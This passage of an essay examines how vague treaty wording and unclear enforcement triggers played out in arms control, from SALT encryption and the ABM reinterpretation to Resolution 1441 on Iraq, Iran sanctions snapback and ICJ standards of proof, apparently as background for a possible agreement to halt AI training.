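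Graham and Ifft are reluctant to call the clause a mistake. Washington believed the alternative was no clause at all, which would have made encryption plainly legal. The vague version gave the United States grounds to complain, and it might have restrained the Soviet Union if the treaty had come into force. (The Senate never approved SALT II, though both sides informally observed it until 1986.) This is the best argument for vague wording in the arms control record, but it holds only if complaining achieves something. Here the complaint didn't stop the encryption, but it kept the subject on the agenda. The START treaty of 1991 required both sides to broadcast their telemetry unencrypted, with narrow exceptions.

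### The ABM Treaty and its second meaning

In the SALT cases both sides knew they had left a term open. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty shows that a government can also discover an ambiguity long after signing. The treaty restricted defences against nuclear missiles, on the theory that neither side would attack without a shield against retaliation. The parties promised not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. A separate agreed statement dealt with future defences based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

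In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build a missile shield, partly with space weapons. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned developing and testing space-based systems, but in October 1985 his administration declared that this ban applied only to technology that existed in 1972. Under this reading, the United States could develop and test lasers in space but not deploy them.

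The argument was over the definition of an ABM system. The treaty describes it as a system to counter missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. Under the older reading, anything that served this purpose was an ABM system, and the list only gave examples from the time. The new reading limited the definition to the listed components. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, conceded that the older reading was "plausible" but found ambiguities in the text, the negotiating record and the Senate's debates.

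Koplow reports that most senior members of the American negotiating team rejected the new reading, and that Paul Nitze, the only former negotiator working for Reagan, was also the only one to endorse it. The Soviet Union rejected it as well. Sofaer then told the Senate that it had consented to the treaty itself, regardless of the explanations it had received. Senators were outraged because they had relied on those explanations when they approved the text by 88 votes to 2.

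The administration never gave up its legal claim, but it agreed to follow the older reading as a matter of policy. Congress made this harder to reverse by funding only tests on a list that both branches accepted as lawful under the older reading. President Bill Clinton's administration formally returned to that reading in 1993. In 2002 the United States left the treaty, using an escape clause like the one described earlier. The treaty gave nobody the power to settle its meaning, so Congress did the most to contain the dispute, through its control of the budget. A government with no independent legislature could have adopted the new reading and started testing.

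The same treaty produced one of the few cases in which the accused state conceded. It required each side to place its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, so that they would be little use for guiding a missile defence. Radars for tracking objects in space were exempt, but the text had no criteria for telling the two apart. The Soviet Union built a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia and facing inwards, and described it as a space tracker. The United States charged a violation in 1984 and later refused to sign any new strategic arms treaty until Moscow dealt with the radar. In 1989 Soviet foreign minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted the violation and promised to dismantle the radar.

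Graham and Ifft conclude that the Soviet excuse lacked credibility. A satellite could photograph the radar's position and direction, so the facts were hard to dispute even though the exemption was unclear. The admission still came only after five years, under American pressure and a reforming government in Moscow.

### What counts as a nuclear explosion?

Nuclear testing treaties contain several kinds of undefined terms. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty bans any test that causes "radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the testing state. In English, "debris" includes radioactive gas, but the equally valid Russian text uses a word that both sides took to mean particles. Gas often leaks from underground tests, and the United States and the Soviet Union accused each other of violations for years. Graham and Ifft attribute the mismatch to carelessness.

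The next treaty contained a deliberately vague term that caused no trouble. In 1974 the two sides limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, a measure of explosive power equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. Even a bomb's designers can't predict its power exactly, so the parties agreed that one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year would not count as violations. They didn't define "slight", but little depended on the word because it allowed only small excesses over an exact limit. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but that argument was about how to estimate a bomb's power from seismic waves.

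Far more depends on an undefined term in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty prohibits its members from carrying out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define a nuclear explosion. The definition matters because weapons laboratories can compress plutonium with conventional explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, or compress it slightly harder and start one that releases as much energy as a few kilograms of TNT. The conventional explosives may release more energy than the plutonium does.

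During the negotiations, the nuclear powers at first wanted to exempt small tests but disagreed about how small. In 1995 the United States endorsed a ban with no exemptions, which its officials call the "zero-yield" standard. They interpret it as prohibiting any experiment that starts a self-sustaining chain reaction. The US government later told the Senate that it had considered a technical definition unnecessary and probably problematic. A definition would have reopened the bargaining, and a detailed one might have revealed what the laboratories were doing.

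Since 2019 American officials have accused first Russia and then China of activities that may not meet this standard, which both countries deny. The accusations returned to diplomacy in the autumn of 2026, when American officials asked China in talks to explain reported very low-yield tests, according to Life.ru's *США потребовали от Китая объяснений по ядерным испытаниям и оружию* (2026), a Russian report based on the *Wall Street Journal*. Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*, describe an American push for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites.

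On 30 September the United States set off a chemical explosion underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear ones (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026). The explosion imitated a "decoupled" test, in which a country fires a bomb in a large underground space so that the surrounding rock shakes less. China has allegedly been doing this kind of testing in secret, according to Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026).

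These accusations mix a question of fact with a question of meaning. If China muffled an ordinary nuclear test in a cavern, it carried out a nuclear explosion under any definition, and the only difficulty is proving it. But if a laboratory released the energy of a few kilograms of TNT, the parties could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether it was an "explosion". Tests of that size, where the definition is least clear, are also the hardest to detect.

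The open term did not stop countries from joining. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* ("A treaty untested by time", 2026) reported in September that a 179th country had ratified. But the treaty is still not in force, because several of the 44 named states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The inspections that could test an accusation are therefore unavailable. For thirty years the main restraint has been a voluntary moratorium, and *Kommersant* reports that the current American administration's approach has put even this in doubt.

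### An experiment with 450 lawyers

Case histories like these can't isolate the effect of a treaty's wording, because the treaties also differed in subject, parties and politics. Canfil tried to isolate it with a randomised experiment. He predicted that generality and vagueness would have opposite effects when a new technology appeared.

Canfil illustrates this with a well-known example from legal philosophy, a rule against vehicles in a park. Suppose a town bans "horse-drawn carriages" in 1885. The car arrives the next year, and drivers can fairly say that the rule doesn't cover them. If the town had banned "vehicles" instead, nearly everyone would agree that a car is a vehicle. Readers tend to agree on how to apply a general word because they only have to decide whether the new thing belongs to the existing category. But a vague word makes a strict reading and a lenient one equally defensible,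 so Canfil expects readers to divide according to their interests.

The 450 participants were law students and lawyers, who competed for about $25,000 in prizes by writing a legal opinion. The case was set in 2039. A treaty limited every country to 1,000 "restricted" satellites, and one country had invented a new kind. If the new satellite counted as restricted, launching it would put the country over its limit. Canfil varied three features of the case, which gave eight versions (2 × 2 × 2), and assigned each participant to one of them at random:

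| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Familiar, with small changes to a repeating orbit | Novel, with an orbit that never exactly repeats and depends on the Earth, Sun and Moon together |
| Treaty text | Specific, for example "planetary barycenter" (a planet's centre of mass) | Looser, for example "gravitational centerpoint" |
| Client | A neutral registration authority | The inventing country's government, which badly wanted the satellite |

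Participants decided whether the treaty restricted the satellite and rated their confidence. Canfil combined the two answers into a seven-point score, with positive numbers for "restricted" and negative numbers for "not restricted."

With the specific text, participants readily applied the treaty to the familiar satellite (an estimate of 1.659) and resisted applying it to the novel one (−4.837). Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. The seven-point scale runs from −3 to +3, so −4.837 can't be an average score. Both estimates are most likely regression coefficients, which measure differences between groups. If so, specific wording raised the score for a familiar satellite by 1.659 points, and novelty shifted this effect by −4.837. For the novel satellite, specific wording would have lowered the score by about 3.2 points (1.659 − 4.837 = −3.178), roughly half the length of the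 scale.

Participants given the looser text tended to read it as restricting both satellites. Advising the eager government instead of the neutral authority made little difference, moving the score by −0.272, too small a change to distinguish from zero. The participants' essays suggest why. Those who advised the neutral authority mostly relied on the plain meaning of the words. Those who advised the government reached the same conclusion but wrote more about credibility, warning that other countries would see a lenient reading as cheating.

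Canfil's experiment is good evidence that a specific list can fail when technology changes, but weaker evidence about vagueness, because the looser text contained two general provisions and two vague ones. He mixed them on purpose, reasoning that if readers still agreed, generality must have outweighed vagueness. But no group read a treaty that was only vague, so the experiment didn't directly test his prediction that vagueness divides readers. The encryption dispute and the arguments over "peaceful purposes" support that prediction. The word "slight" was harmless, which suggests that the prediction holds mainly when the stakes are high.

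The sample also has limits. Canfil recruited through five American law schools, and the typical participant had just graduated or was about to. A third were not American and about four in ten reported some experience practising law, but few had advised a government on a matter of national survival. The prizes rewarded clear and persuasive writing, which may have favoured safe, conventional arguments. A government lawyer faces a different kind of pressure when the minister has already decided to launch and can ask another lawyer for an opinion.

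The scenario also removed much of what makes arms control difficult. Participants received a technical report describing the satellite's features and had no reason to doubt it, so they only had to classify a known object. They did not have to decide whether a rival was hiding something or how much evidence would prove it. The experiment is therefore relevant to the condition in a trigger clause, but not to the standard of proof for showing that the condition has been met.

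### Tear gas and novichok

Canfil supports the experiment with two historical cases. The first concerns the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and its general ban on poisonous gases in war. When American and South Vietnamese forces used powerful new tear gases in 1965, foreign governments objected that the ban covered them. American officials looked for a narrower reading but found little support for one. A review in 1969 concluded that the balance of opinion was probably against the American position. In Canfil's account, the United States then conceded, gave up tear gas in war and ratified the protocol in 1975.

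In Koplow's account of the ratification, the administration told the Senate in 1974 that it still believed the protocol allowed tear gas. It offered to give up first use as a matter of national policy, with exceptions such as rescue missions and situations in which enemy troops hid behind civilians. When senators asked whether a later president could widen the exceptions, the administration answered that there would be "no formal legal impediment", though the political repercussions could be extremely grave. So the protocol's general wording led the United States to change its behaviour but not its interpretation of the law.

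Other governments did not fully agree either. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly endorsed the broad reading by 80 votes to 3, but 36 states abstained, and Britain announced a few weeks later that it considered the tear gas CS outside the protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention eventually banned riot control agents "as a method of warfare" in a separate clause. This history supports a modest version of Canfil's theory, in which a state that wants an exception to general wording has to explain why.

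Canfil's second history is about novichok, a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed in secret. In March 2018 attackers used one in Salisbury, England, against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. The Skripals survived, contrary to Canfil's account, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died that July after contact with the same poison. Canfil argues that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not find Russia in breach because the treaty names every banned substance by its chemical structure and novichok was not on the list. They needed two years to amend the list, partly because Russia resisted a broad Western proposal that would have covered hundreds of billions of possible molecules.

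The convention's text contradicts the central step of this argument. Article I bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Article II defines these to include toxic chemicals in general, meaning "any chemical which through its chemical action on life processes can cause death", temporary incapacitation or permanent harm. It exempts chemicals intended for permitted purposes, such as medicine or industry, if their types and quantities fit those purposes. Poisoning a man at his home is not a permitted purpose, so novichok was a banned weapon in 2018 whether or not it was on a list.

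The lists identify the chemicals to which the treaty's extensive verification measures apply, as Beard notes. Because novichok was not on them, states did not have to declare stocks of it under those rules or open them to routine inspection. Canfil is right that a specific list produced this gap. But governments still readily called the attack illegal. Within two weeks, the leaders of Britain, France, Germany and the United States jointly declared that any such use by a member state was "a clear violation" of the convention.

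The convention therefore already has the kind of general ban that Canfil recommends, and its wording resembles the "types and quantities" test for germs. It also has the detailed lists, declarations and inspectors that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. In 2018, its members could not settle who was behind the attack. Britain blamed the Russian state and published evidence, and Russia denied everything. The chemical weapons inspectors confirmed which poison the attackers had used but did not rule on who was responsible.

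## What happened when the trigger for enforcement was left open?

An accusation under an arms control treaty usually leads to more diplomacy, but two UN Security Council resolutions provided for heavier consequences. Resolution 1441 of November 2002 warned Iraq of "serious consequences" if it kept violating its duty to disarm, and declared that any further failure would be a "material breach". Four months later the United States and Britain invaded. Resolution 2231 of July 2015 provided for UN sanctions on Iran to return after "significant non-performance" of a nuclear agreement, and three European governments used that provision in 2025. The Council did not define "material breach" or "significant non-performance". Resolution 1441 also left unclear how the decision to enforce would be made, while Resolution 2231 set out a procedure and specified its timing almost to the day.

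### Two readings of Resolution 1441

The dispute over Iraq involved two older resolutions. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, Resolution 678 authorised other states to drive it out by force. In 1991, Resolution 687 set the ceasefire terms and obliged Iraq to give up its weapons of mass destruction. By the autumn of 2002, President George W. Bush had made clear that he meant to remove Iraq's leader, Saddam Hussein, from power.

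Negotiators spent eight weeks on the five pages of Resolution 1441, and all fifteen members of the Security Council voted for it. The Council found Iraq already in material breach, gave it "a final opportunity" to comply and sent inspectors back with stronger powers. If the inspectors reported a new failure to comply, the Council would meet at once to "consider the situation". The text did not specify how serious a failure had to be, how much evidence was needed or whether the Council had to vote before anyone used force.

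Lord Goldsmith, the British attorney general, published the legal case for war on 17 March 2003. Byers reproduces it in nine steps, which reduce to six:

1. Resolution 678 authorised force to free Kuwait and restore peace and security in the area.
2. Resolution 687 suspended that authority but did not end it.
3. A material breach of the ceasefire terms revives the authority.
4. In Resolution 1441 the Council found Iraq in material breach and decided that any further failure to comply would be another one.
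5. Iraq failed to comply, so the authority to use force had revived.
6. The Council only had to discuss Iraq's failures. If it had wanted a further decision before any use of force, it would have written that into the text.

Opponents of the war drew the reverse conclusion from the same resolutions:

1. Resolution 687 ended the authority to use force, and the Council reserved any "further steps" for itself.
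2. The ceasefire agreement was between Iraq and the Council, so a breach could not give individual states back their right to fight.
3. Resolution 1441 declares a material breach but attaches no legal consequence to it. The concept comes from the law of treaties and has no settled meaning in UN law.
4. The text does not contain "use all necessary means", the Council's traditional formula for authorising force.
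5. After the vote, every member, including the United States and Britain, publicly confirmed that the resolution contained no "automaticity" for the use of force.

Both arguments use the word "consider". The British government pointed out that several members had wanted the text to require a Council decision, and that the final version did not require one. Its opponents could reply that there was little reason to call an urgent meeting on securing peace if any state was already free to go to war.

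Byers thinks both readings are plausible and does not try to settle the argument. He says lawyers chose between them according to what they presumed about unclear resolutions. Some presumed that the Council wants states to obey its demands, so an unclear text probably allows enforcement. Byers prefers the presumption that only clear words can authorise an attack, because the accused state had no part in writing the resolution. The International Court of Justice had listed the considerations for interpreting resolutions in 1971, including the wording and the debates, but had not ranked them. No court had jurisdiction over the Iraq dispute.

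### Did the Council intend the ambiguity?

Byers infers that the ambiguity was deliberate, partly because government lawyers had eight weeks to rule out one reading or the other and ruled out neither. He also reports a conversation from February 2003, when Britain and the United States were seeking another resolution to support an invasion. The French ambassador in Washington, Jean-David Levitte, reportedly urged the White House to drop the attempt. Levitte warned that going to war without a new resolution would leave the legality "hazy", but going to war after failing to get one would be clearly illegal. He also reportedly told Vice-President Dick Cheney that the two governments should "agree to disagree".

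This is good evidence that France understood the ambiguity by February. It is weaker evidence of what France intended in November.

British government papers provide better evidence. The Iraq Inquiry, a British public inquiry that reported in 2016, examined them in *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*. It concluded that the resolution was a compromise whose drafting "fixes" created "deliberate ambiguities" about how serious a failure would count as a material breach, who would decide that one had occurred, and whether using force would require a second resolution.

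The papers also show that in September 2002 Jack Straw, the British foreign secretary, advised Prime Minister Tony Blair that a finding of material breach was "designed to provide the necessary legal cover". Britain's ambassador to the UN had judged that China, France and Russia would never accept an explicit authorisation of force. The United States would "adamantly oppose" any requirement for a further resolution. Each side could block the other's clear text, so the only text they could all accept left the question open. In mid-October Blair and Straw decided not to raise the matter of a second resolution for the time being, to keep up the pressure on Iraq.

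### Damage control or cover for war?

Byers defends the ambiguity because it limited the damage to international law. In June 2002 Bush had claimed a wider right to attack countries that might become a threat. International law develops partly through what states do and what other states accept, so an invasion justified only on that ground could have weakened the general ban on force. France and Russia left the United States and Britain a plausible argument from existing resolutions, which made the dispute about one document rather than the general rule. They also protected the Council's central role, and with it the value of their own vetoes.

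Some of the record supports this. In his published argument, Goldsmith relies entirely on Council resolutions and does not claim pre-emptive self-defence. The Council also worded its next resolutions on Iraq very tightly, so that nobody could read them as approving the invasion after the fact. Byers mentions this as a sign of new caution. The tighter wording could mean that the damage was limited, or that governments had learned how much harm an unclear text could do.

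The defence also assumes that the war was coming anyway. This is plausible for the United States but less clear for Britain. Blair had assured Bush several times that Britain would use force if the Council failed to act, but he faced a sceptical public. In a YouGov poll taken days before the invasion, 76 per cent of respondents said that Britain should contribute troops if the Council decided on military action, but only 32 per cent said so if the United States acted without a majority on the Council. Byers himself writes that it mattered greatly to British voters that the government could show the war was "not demonstrably illegal". In another poll, 77 per cent of Americans said that the United States absolutely needed British support. We can't know what would have happened with a clearer resolution, but the unclear one made it politically easier to join the war.

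The Inquiry's evidence also weakens Byers's more generous view that each government probably believed its own reading to be correct. During the negotiations, the Foreign Office's lawyers advised that the drafts would not authorise force without a further Council decision. Goldsmith told Blair on 22 October that the latest draft would not authorise force by itself, though he reserved his final view. Straw told Goldsmith that he accepted the need for a second resolution "unless circumstances changed", but could not admit this publicly for tactical reasons. When the government could not get a second resolution, it relied instead on the reading that its own lawyers had doubted.

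One of those lawyers was Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser. Byers thinks a purpose-based approach led Washington and London to their reading, and he uses an article by Wood to illustrate that approach. But as an official, Wood advised that a further decision was necessary, so a difference in legal method can't fully explain the British position.

The resolution brought back inspectors with stronger powers, which gained some time. But the Iraq Inquiry notes that the long negotiation pushed the inspectors' first compulsory update to mid-February 2003, and that the text did not specify what would happen after that. American military planning followed a separate timetable. With no agreed standard of proof or judge, the governments with troops on the border could decide for themselves that Iraq had missed its chance. After the invasion, American-led teams found no evidence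 that Saddam Hussein had posed an imminent threat.

Byers returned to the subject in *Still agreeing to disagree*, which adds resolutions on Libya (2011) and on Syria and Iraq (2015) and distinguishes five forms of constructive ambiguity. It rejects the view that deliberate ambiguity is a "design weakness". But a 2008 study by Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, found that clearer language makes a decision more likely to be effective and credible, and that the Council seemed increasingly aware of this. The 2011 and 2015 resolutions suggest that the Council kept using ambiguous language anyway.

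These assessments use different tests of success. Ambiguity may have helped to protect the general rules on the use of force, as Byers argues. But it worked poorly as a trigger, because everyone should be able to tell from a trigger whether the consequence is due. In March 2003 the members of the Security Council could not agree on whether it was, and the invasion went ahead.

### A veto in reverse

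In July 2015, Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), known as the Iran nuclear deal, with China, France, Russia, Britain, the United States and Germany. The European Union also took part. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and intrusive inspections in return for relief from sanctions that the UN Security Council had imposed between 2006 and 2010. The Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and annexed its text.

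Western governments worried about what would happen if Iran cheated. The Council needs nine votes out of fifteen to impose sanctions, and any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto them. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association, an American research group, explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* that the negotiators therefore wanted a route to sanctions that no veto could block. Their solution, known as "snapback", changed the question that the Council would vote on:

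| | Ordinary sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Continuing the relief from sanctions |
| What the resolution needs | Nine votes and no veto | Nine votes and no veto |
| Result of a single veto | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

Lawyers call snapback a reverse veto. It kept the Council's voting rules the same but changed the outcome of a deadlock. Russia could ordinarily protect Iran by voting no, but under snapback it needed the Council to pass a resolution, which France, Britain or the United States could each veto.

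Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025) and Sedehi, in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, describe the full procedure:

1. A participant that thinks another is breaking the deal takes its complaint to the Joint Commission, a body made up of the participants. The Commission has 15 days.
2. Foreign ministers then have 15 days. A three-member Advisory Board can give a non-binding opinion, also within 15 days.
3. The Commission has 5 days to consider the Board's opinion.
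4. If the complaining state is still dissatisfied, and believes that the problem amounts to significant non-performance, it may notify the Security Council.
5. Any Council member may propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody has done so within 10 days, the Council's president must.
6. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, the old sanctions return automatically.

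The Board can work at the same time as the ministers, so the dispute stage should take no more than 35 days (15 + 15 + 5). The longest path from complaint to sanctions is then about 65 days.

The deal does not define "significant", but a definition would matter little under this procedure, because the complaining state only has to believe that Iran broke its promises, not prove it to the Council. A state that leaves an arms control treaty similarly decides for itself whether extraordinary events justify its departure. The burden of proof in effect falls on those who want the sanctions relief to continue.

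The snapback provision let a single government end the deal, in principle even over a minor breach. The negotiators put a time limit on this power. Resolution 2231, including the snapback provision, was set to expire on 18 October 2025, "Termination Day".

### The American attempt of 2020

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored US sanctions. A year later, Iran began to exceed the agreed limits. In August 2020, with a UN arms embargo on Iran about to expire, the Trump administration tried to use snapback.

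The attempt failed over the word "participant", which nobody had treated as difficult. Only a participant could notify the Council. The United States argued that it still qualified because Resolution 2231 listed it by name among the participants. Most other members answered that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant. The Council's president that month declined to act on the American notification. In September the United States announced that the sanctions were back, but almost every other government carried on as before.

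In 2020, an unclear entry requirement stopped the whole procedure, while the unclear condition did no harm. The Council's presidency, which rotates every month, also had more influence than the text suggested, because the automatic steps might never start if the president did not accept a notification as valid.

### The European notification of 2025

France, Germany and Britain (the E3) had referred Iran's violations to the dispute process in January 2020, then suspended the case and returned to it in 2025. That June the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear facilities, and Iran stopped cooperating with the inspectors. The E3 wanted the procedure finished before October, when the provision would expire and Russia would take over the presidency.

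The E3 notified the Council on 28 August. Their letter cited a stockpile of more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit. Several hundred kilograms of it had reached 60 per cent purity, when the deal allowed 3.67 per cent and weapons need about 90. The letter also listed thousands of advanced centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) and enrichment at prohibited sites. Because the deal set limits in kilograms and percentages, the E3 could show that the breach was enormous without having to define what counted as significant.

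The E3 also offered to delay the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 8 September South Korea, which held the presidency, introduced the required draft to continue sanctions relief (Security Council Report, 2025). The Council did not adopt it, and a later Russian and Chinese draft to extend the deal for six months also failed. The 30 days ran out on the night of 27–28 September, and the sanctions came back into force, according to the E3, the United States and UN staff.

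### The objections of Iran, Russia and China

Iran, Russia and China replied that no snapback had taken place. They considered the E3's notification void, so in their view Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October 2025 and the UN sanctions ended permanently.

The most substantial objection from Iran and its allies concerns the dispute process. Paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 mentions only the notification and the 30 days, but paragraph 36 of the annexed deal requires a complaint to pass through the Joint Commission and the later stages first. They argue that the two paragraphs form a single procedure. Sedehi notes that after the E3 opened a case in 2020, the Commission never met on it and the later stages never happened. The E3 had made the same argument themselves when they told Iran that it could not cut back its commitments before exhausting the process.

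A Russian note to the UN, *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i.* (Polyanskiy, 2025), takes the argument further. It lists "serious procedural gaps" in paragraph 36, which does not specify how the process starts, when the countdown begins, whether the days are calendar or working days, or how a case moves from one stage to the next. Russia concluded that nobody could start the process until the participants had filled these gaps by consensus.

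The gaps are real, but the conclusion is hard to accept because it would defeat the purpose of the mechanism. Iran and Russia were both participants, so requiring consensus would have given each of them the veto that the drafters designed snapback to remove. Still, the E3 would have had a stronger case if they had pressed their 2020 complaint through every stage.

Iran and its allies also argued that a government can't claim rights under a deal it has broken, and that the E3 had gone along with American sanctions and kept some of their own past the agreed date. On this view, Iran's excess uranium was a lawful response to other states' violations. Sedehi points out that the International Court of Justice has been cautious about this kind of argument, known as the "clean hands" doctrine, and has generally not accepted it. He thinks Iran would do better to rely on good faith and reciprocity.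 Iran also said that it had signed a new cooperation agreement with the IAEA on 9 September 2025, during the 30 days, and that the E3 had continued anyway.

None of these objections depends on the meaning of "significant". Russia denies in its note that Iran's conduct amounted to significant non-performance, but on the ground that Iran was entitled to respond, and it does not dispute the quantities of uranium. The text left the accuser to judge what was significant, so Iran's defenders could gain little by arguing over the vague condition and had to challenge the accuser's right to make that judgement.

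### The sanctions in late 2026

The restored resolutions prohibit uranium enrichment in Iran, ban arms deals with it, freeze Iranian assets and restrict its missile programme. Every UN member is legally required to apply them. To oversee that work, snapback also revived the 1737 Committee, named after the 2006 resolution that created it, and authorised a panel of independent experts to investigate violations.

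Neither body has functioned. The committee consists of all the Council's members and decides by consensus, so one objection blocks a decision, and even its agenda needs general agreement. Russia and China can therefore prevent it from listing new companies or examining a suspected violation. The members also had to approve the panel's experts by consensus. The UN secretary-general proposed candidates, but the members never approved them.

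Russia and China have contested even the right to discuss the subject. The committee is supposed to report to the Council every 90 days, and the United States used its March 2026 presidency to schedule a briefing on the committee's work, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). That month Russia and China said in a joint statement, quoted in The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, that the Council "cannot proceed to re-establish" the committee or its panel. A United Nations press release describes a 2026 meeting at which Russia demanded a vote on whether to hold the meeting at all. China supported the demand, arguing that the Council had never reached a consensus on snapback. Snapback was designed to work without a consensus, so China was objecting to its basic principle.

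The dispute escalated in September 2026, more than six months into a new war in Iran, when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Kossaify, 2026, *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*). A day later, Russia and China opposed an attempt to reactivate the UN's Iran sanctions committee (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*).

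On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American resolution to extend the panel's mandate by a year. Eleven Security Council members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, according to Nichols (2026), in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. The mandate was due to run out on 26 September, so the panel ended without anyone ever having been appointed to it.

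The American deputy ambassador, quoted in the Associated Press's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026), accused Russia and China of hiding their own dealings with Iran. They do have something to lose from investigations. Davenport had pointed out a year earlier that the restored arms embargo would make Iran's supply of drones to Russia illegal.

France promised to study other ways of enforcing the sanctions. One model is the monitoring team that a group of states set up outside the UN after Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024. By 1 October the United States was pressing for a new multilateral body, as Massoud reported in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Such a group can publish evidence, but Russia and China have no duty to cooperate with it.

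Some states therefore treat the sanctions as in force and others do not. The practical effect of this split is uncertain. Davenport expected the UN measures to have little economic effect because American sanctions had already ended most of Iran's legal trade. The UN measures also have not brought inspectors back to the uranium, whose location the IAEA has been unable to verify since the attacks of June 2025.

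### Comparing the triggers

The five elements of a trigger clause show where the resolutions differed:

| Element | Resolution 1441 (Iraq) | Snapback (Iran) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Further "material breach", with no agreed threshold | "Significant non-performance", undefined |
| Standard of proof | Unstated | Unstated, but the accuser's own belief is enough |
| Burden of proof | Iraq had to account for its weapons, but nobody agreed what followed from doubt | On those who want the relief to continue |
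| Decision rule | Unclear whether the Council or individual states decide | One participant notifies, and only a Council resolution within 30 days stops the sanctions |
| Consequence | "Serious consequences" | The return of named sanctions resolutions |

The conditions were about equally vague in both cases. The Iranian case still produced a result because the text specified who could decide and what would happen if everyone else disagreed. In the Iraqi case the decision rule was vague too, and each side could claim the law supported it. A halt agreement could therefore probably tolerate some vagueness about what counts as a dangerous capability if it were exact about who makes the finding. But these are only two cases, and Iran's breach was so large that it barely tested the word "significant". A stockpile 5 per cent over the limit would have been a much harder case.

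A clear decision rule also has to specify who can invoke it and how the process starts. The American attempt failed over who counted as a participant, and the strongest challenge to the European one concerned how the dispute process began. Opponents looked for the least precise step and argued that everything after it was void.

The reverse veto covered only the return of the sanctions. Later steps still followed ordinary rules, so Russia and China could block the appointment of experts and then veto the panel's renewal. The drafters could have protected the monitors in the same way, for instance by keeping the panel in place until the Council voted to abolish it. That would have preserved the panel's mandate, but it would not have secured Russian or Chinese cooperation with its work.

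The governments that declared Iraq in breach needed less cooperation because they had the armies to act on that finding. Sanctions need many governments to apply them, including some that reject the finding of a breach and profit from ignoring it. A halt to AI training would depend even more on an unwilling party, because the accused state would have to stop its own companies.

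## Who decides what counts as proof when a treaty does not say?

Neither Security Council resolution specified how much evidence was needed to establish a breach, and many treaties do not either. Whoever makes the finding therefore chooses the standard. That could be a court, a board of governments, a team of investigators or the accusing state itself, and in practice they have chosen very different standards.

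The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states, is the easiest body to study because its judges publish their reasons. Its Statute contains no standard of proof. In *The Standard of Proof at the ICJ*, Bills (2025) finds no default standard in its case law either, and notes that the judges often don't say which standard they are applying. But they have long asked for stronger proof of graver charges.

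### Graver charges, stronger proof

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters between Albania and the island of Corfu, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain argued, among other things, that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. Its main witness on this point was a former Yugoslav naval officer, who said he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships. The judges were not persuaded, and wrote in their 1949 judgment that a charge "of such exceptional gravity" required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here".

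Britain still won, on a lesser charge. The judges held that Albania must have known about the minefield, because it watched that coast too closely for anyone to lay mines there unseen. They also held that it should have warned approaching ships. They reasoned that a state in sole control of a territory usually controls the evidence as well, so its accuser may rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence. But the inferences drawn from that evidence still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

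The *Oil Platforms* case arose from US Navy attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf in 1987 and 1988, after a missile hit an American-flagged tanker and a mine damaged an American warship. The United States pleaded self-defence. In 2003, fifteen years after the second attack, the judges held that the United States had to prove Iran was responsible for the missile and the mine, and that its evidence was too weak. They described the evidence about the mine as "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Iran's own claim failed on other grounds. Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the other judges for not stating clearly what standard of proof they were using.

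The Court was more explicit in 2007, when it required "fully conclusive" evidence for Bosnia's claim that Serbia had committed genocide during the war of 1992–95. The judges accepted that Bosnian Serb forces had committed genocide at Srebrenica, but did not find enough evidence to hold Serbia responsible for the killings. They did find that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent them. For that charge, they required only a high level of certainty appropriate to its seriousness. Bills points out that news reports described Serbia as "cleared", when the judges had found only that the evidence fell short.

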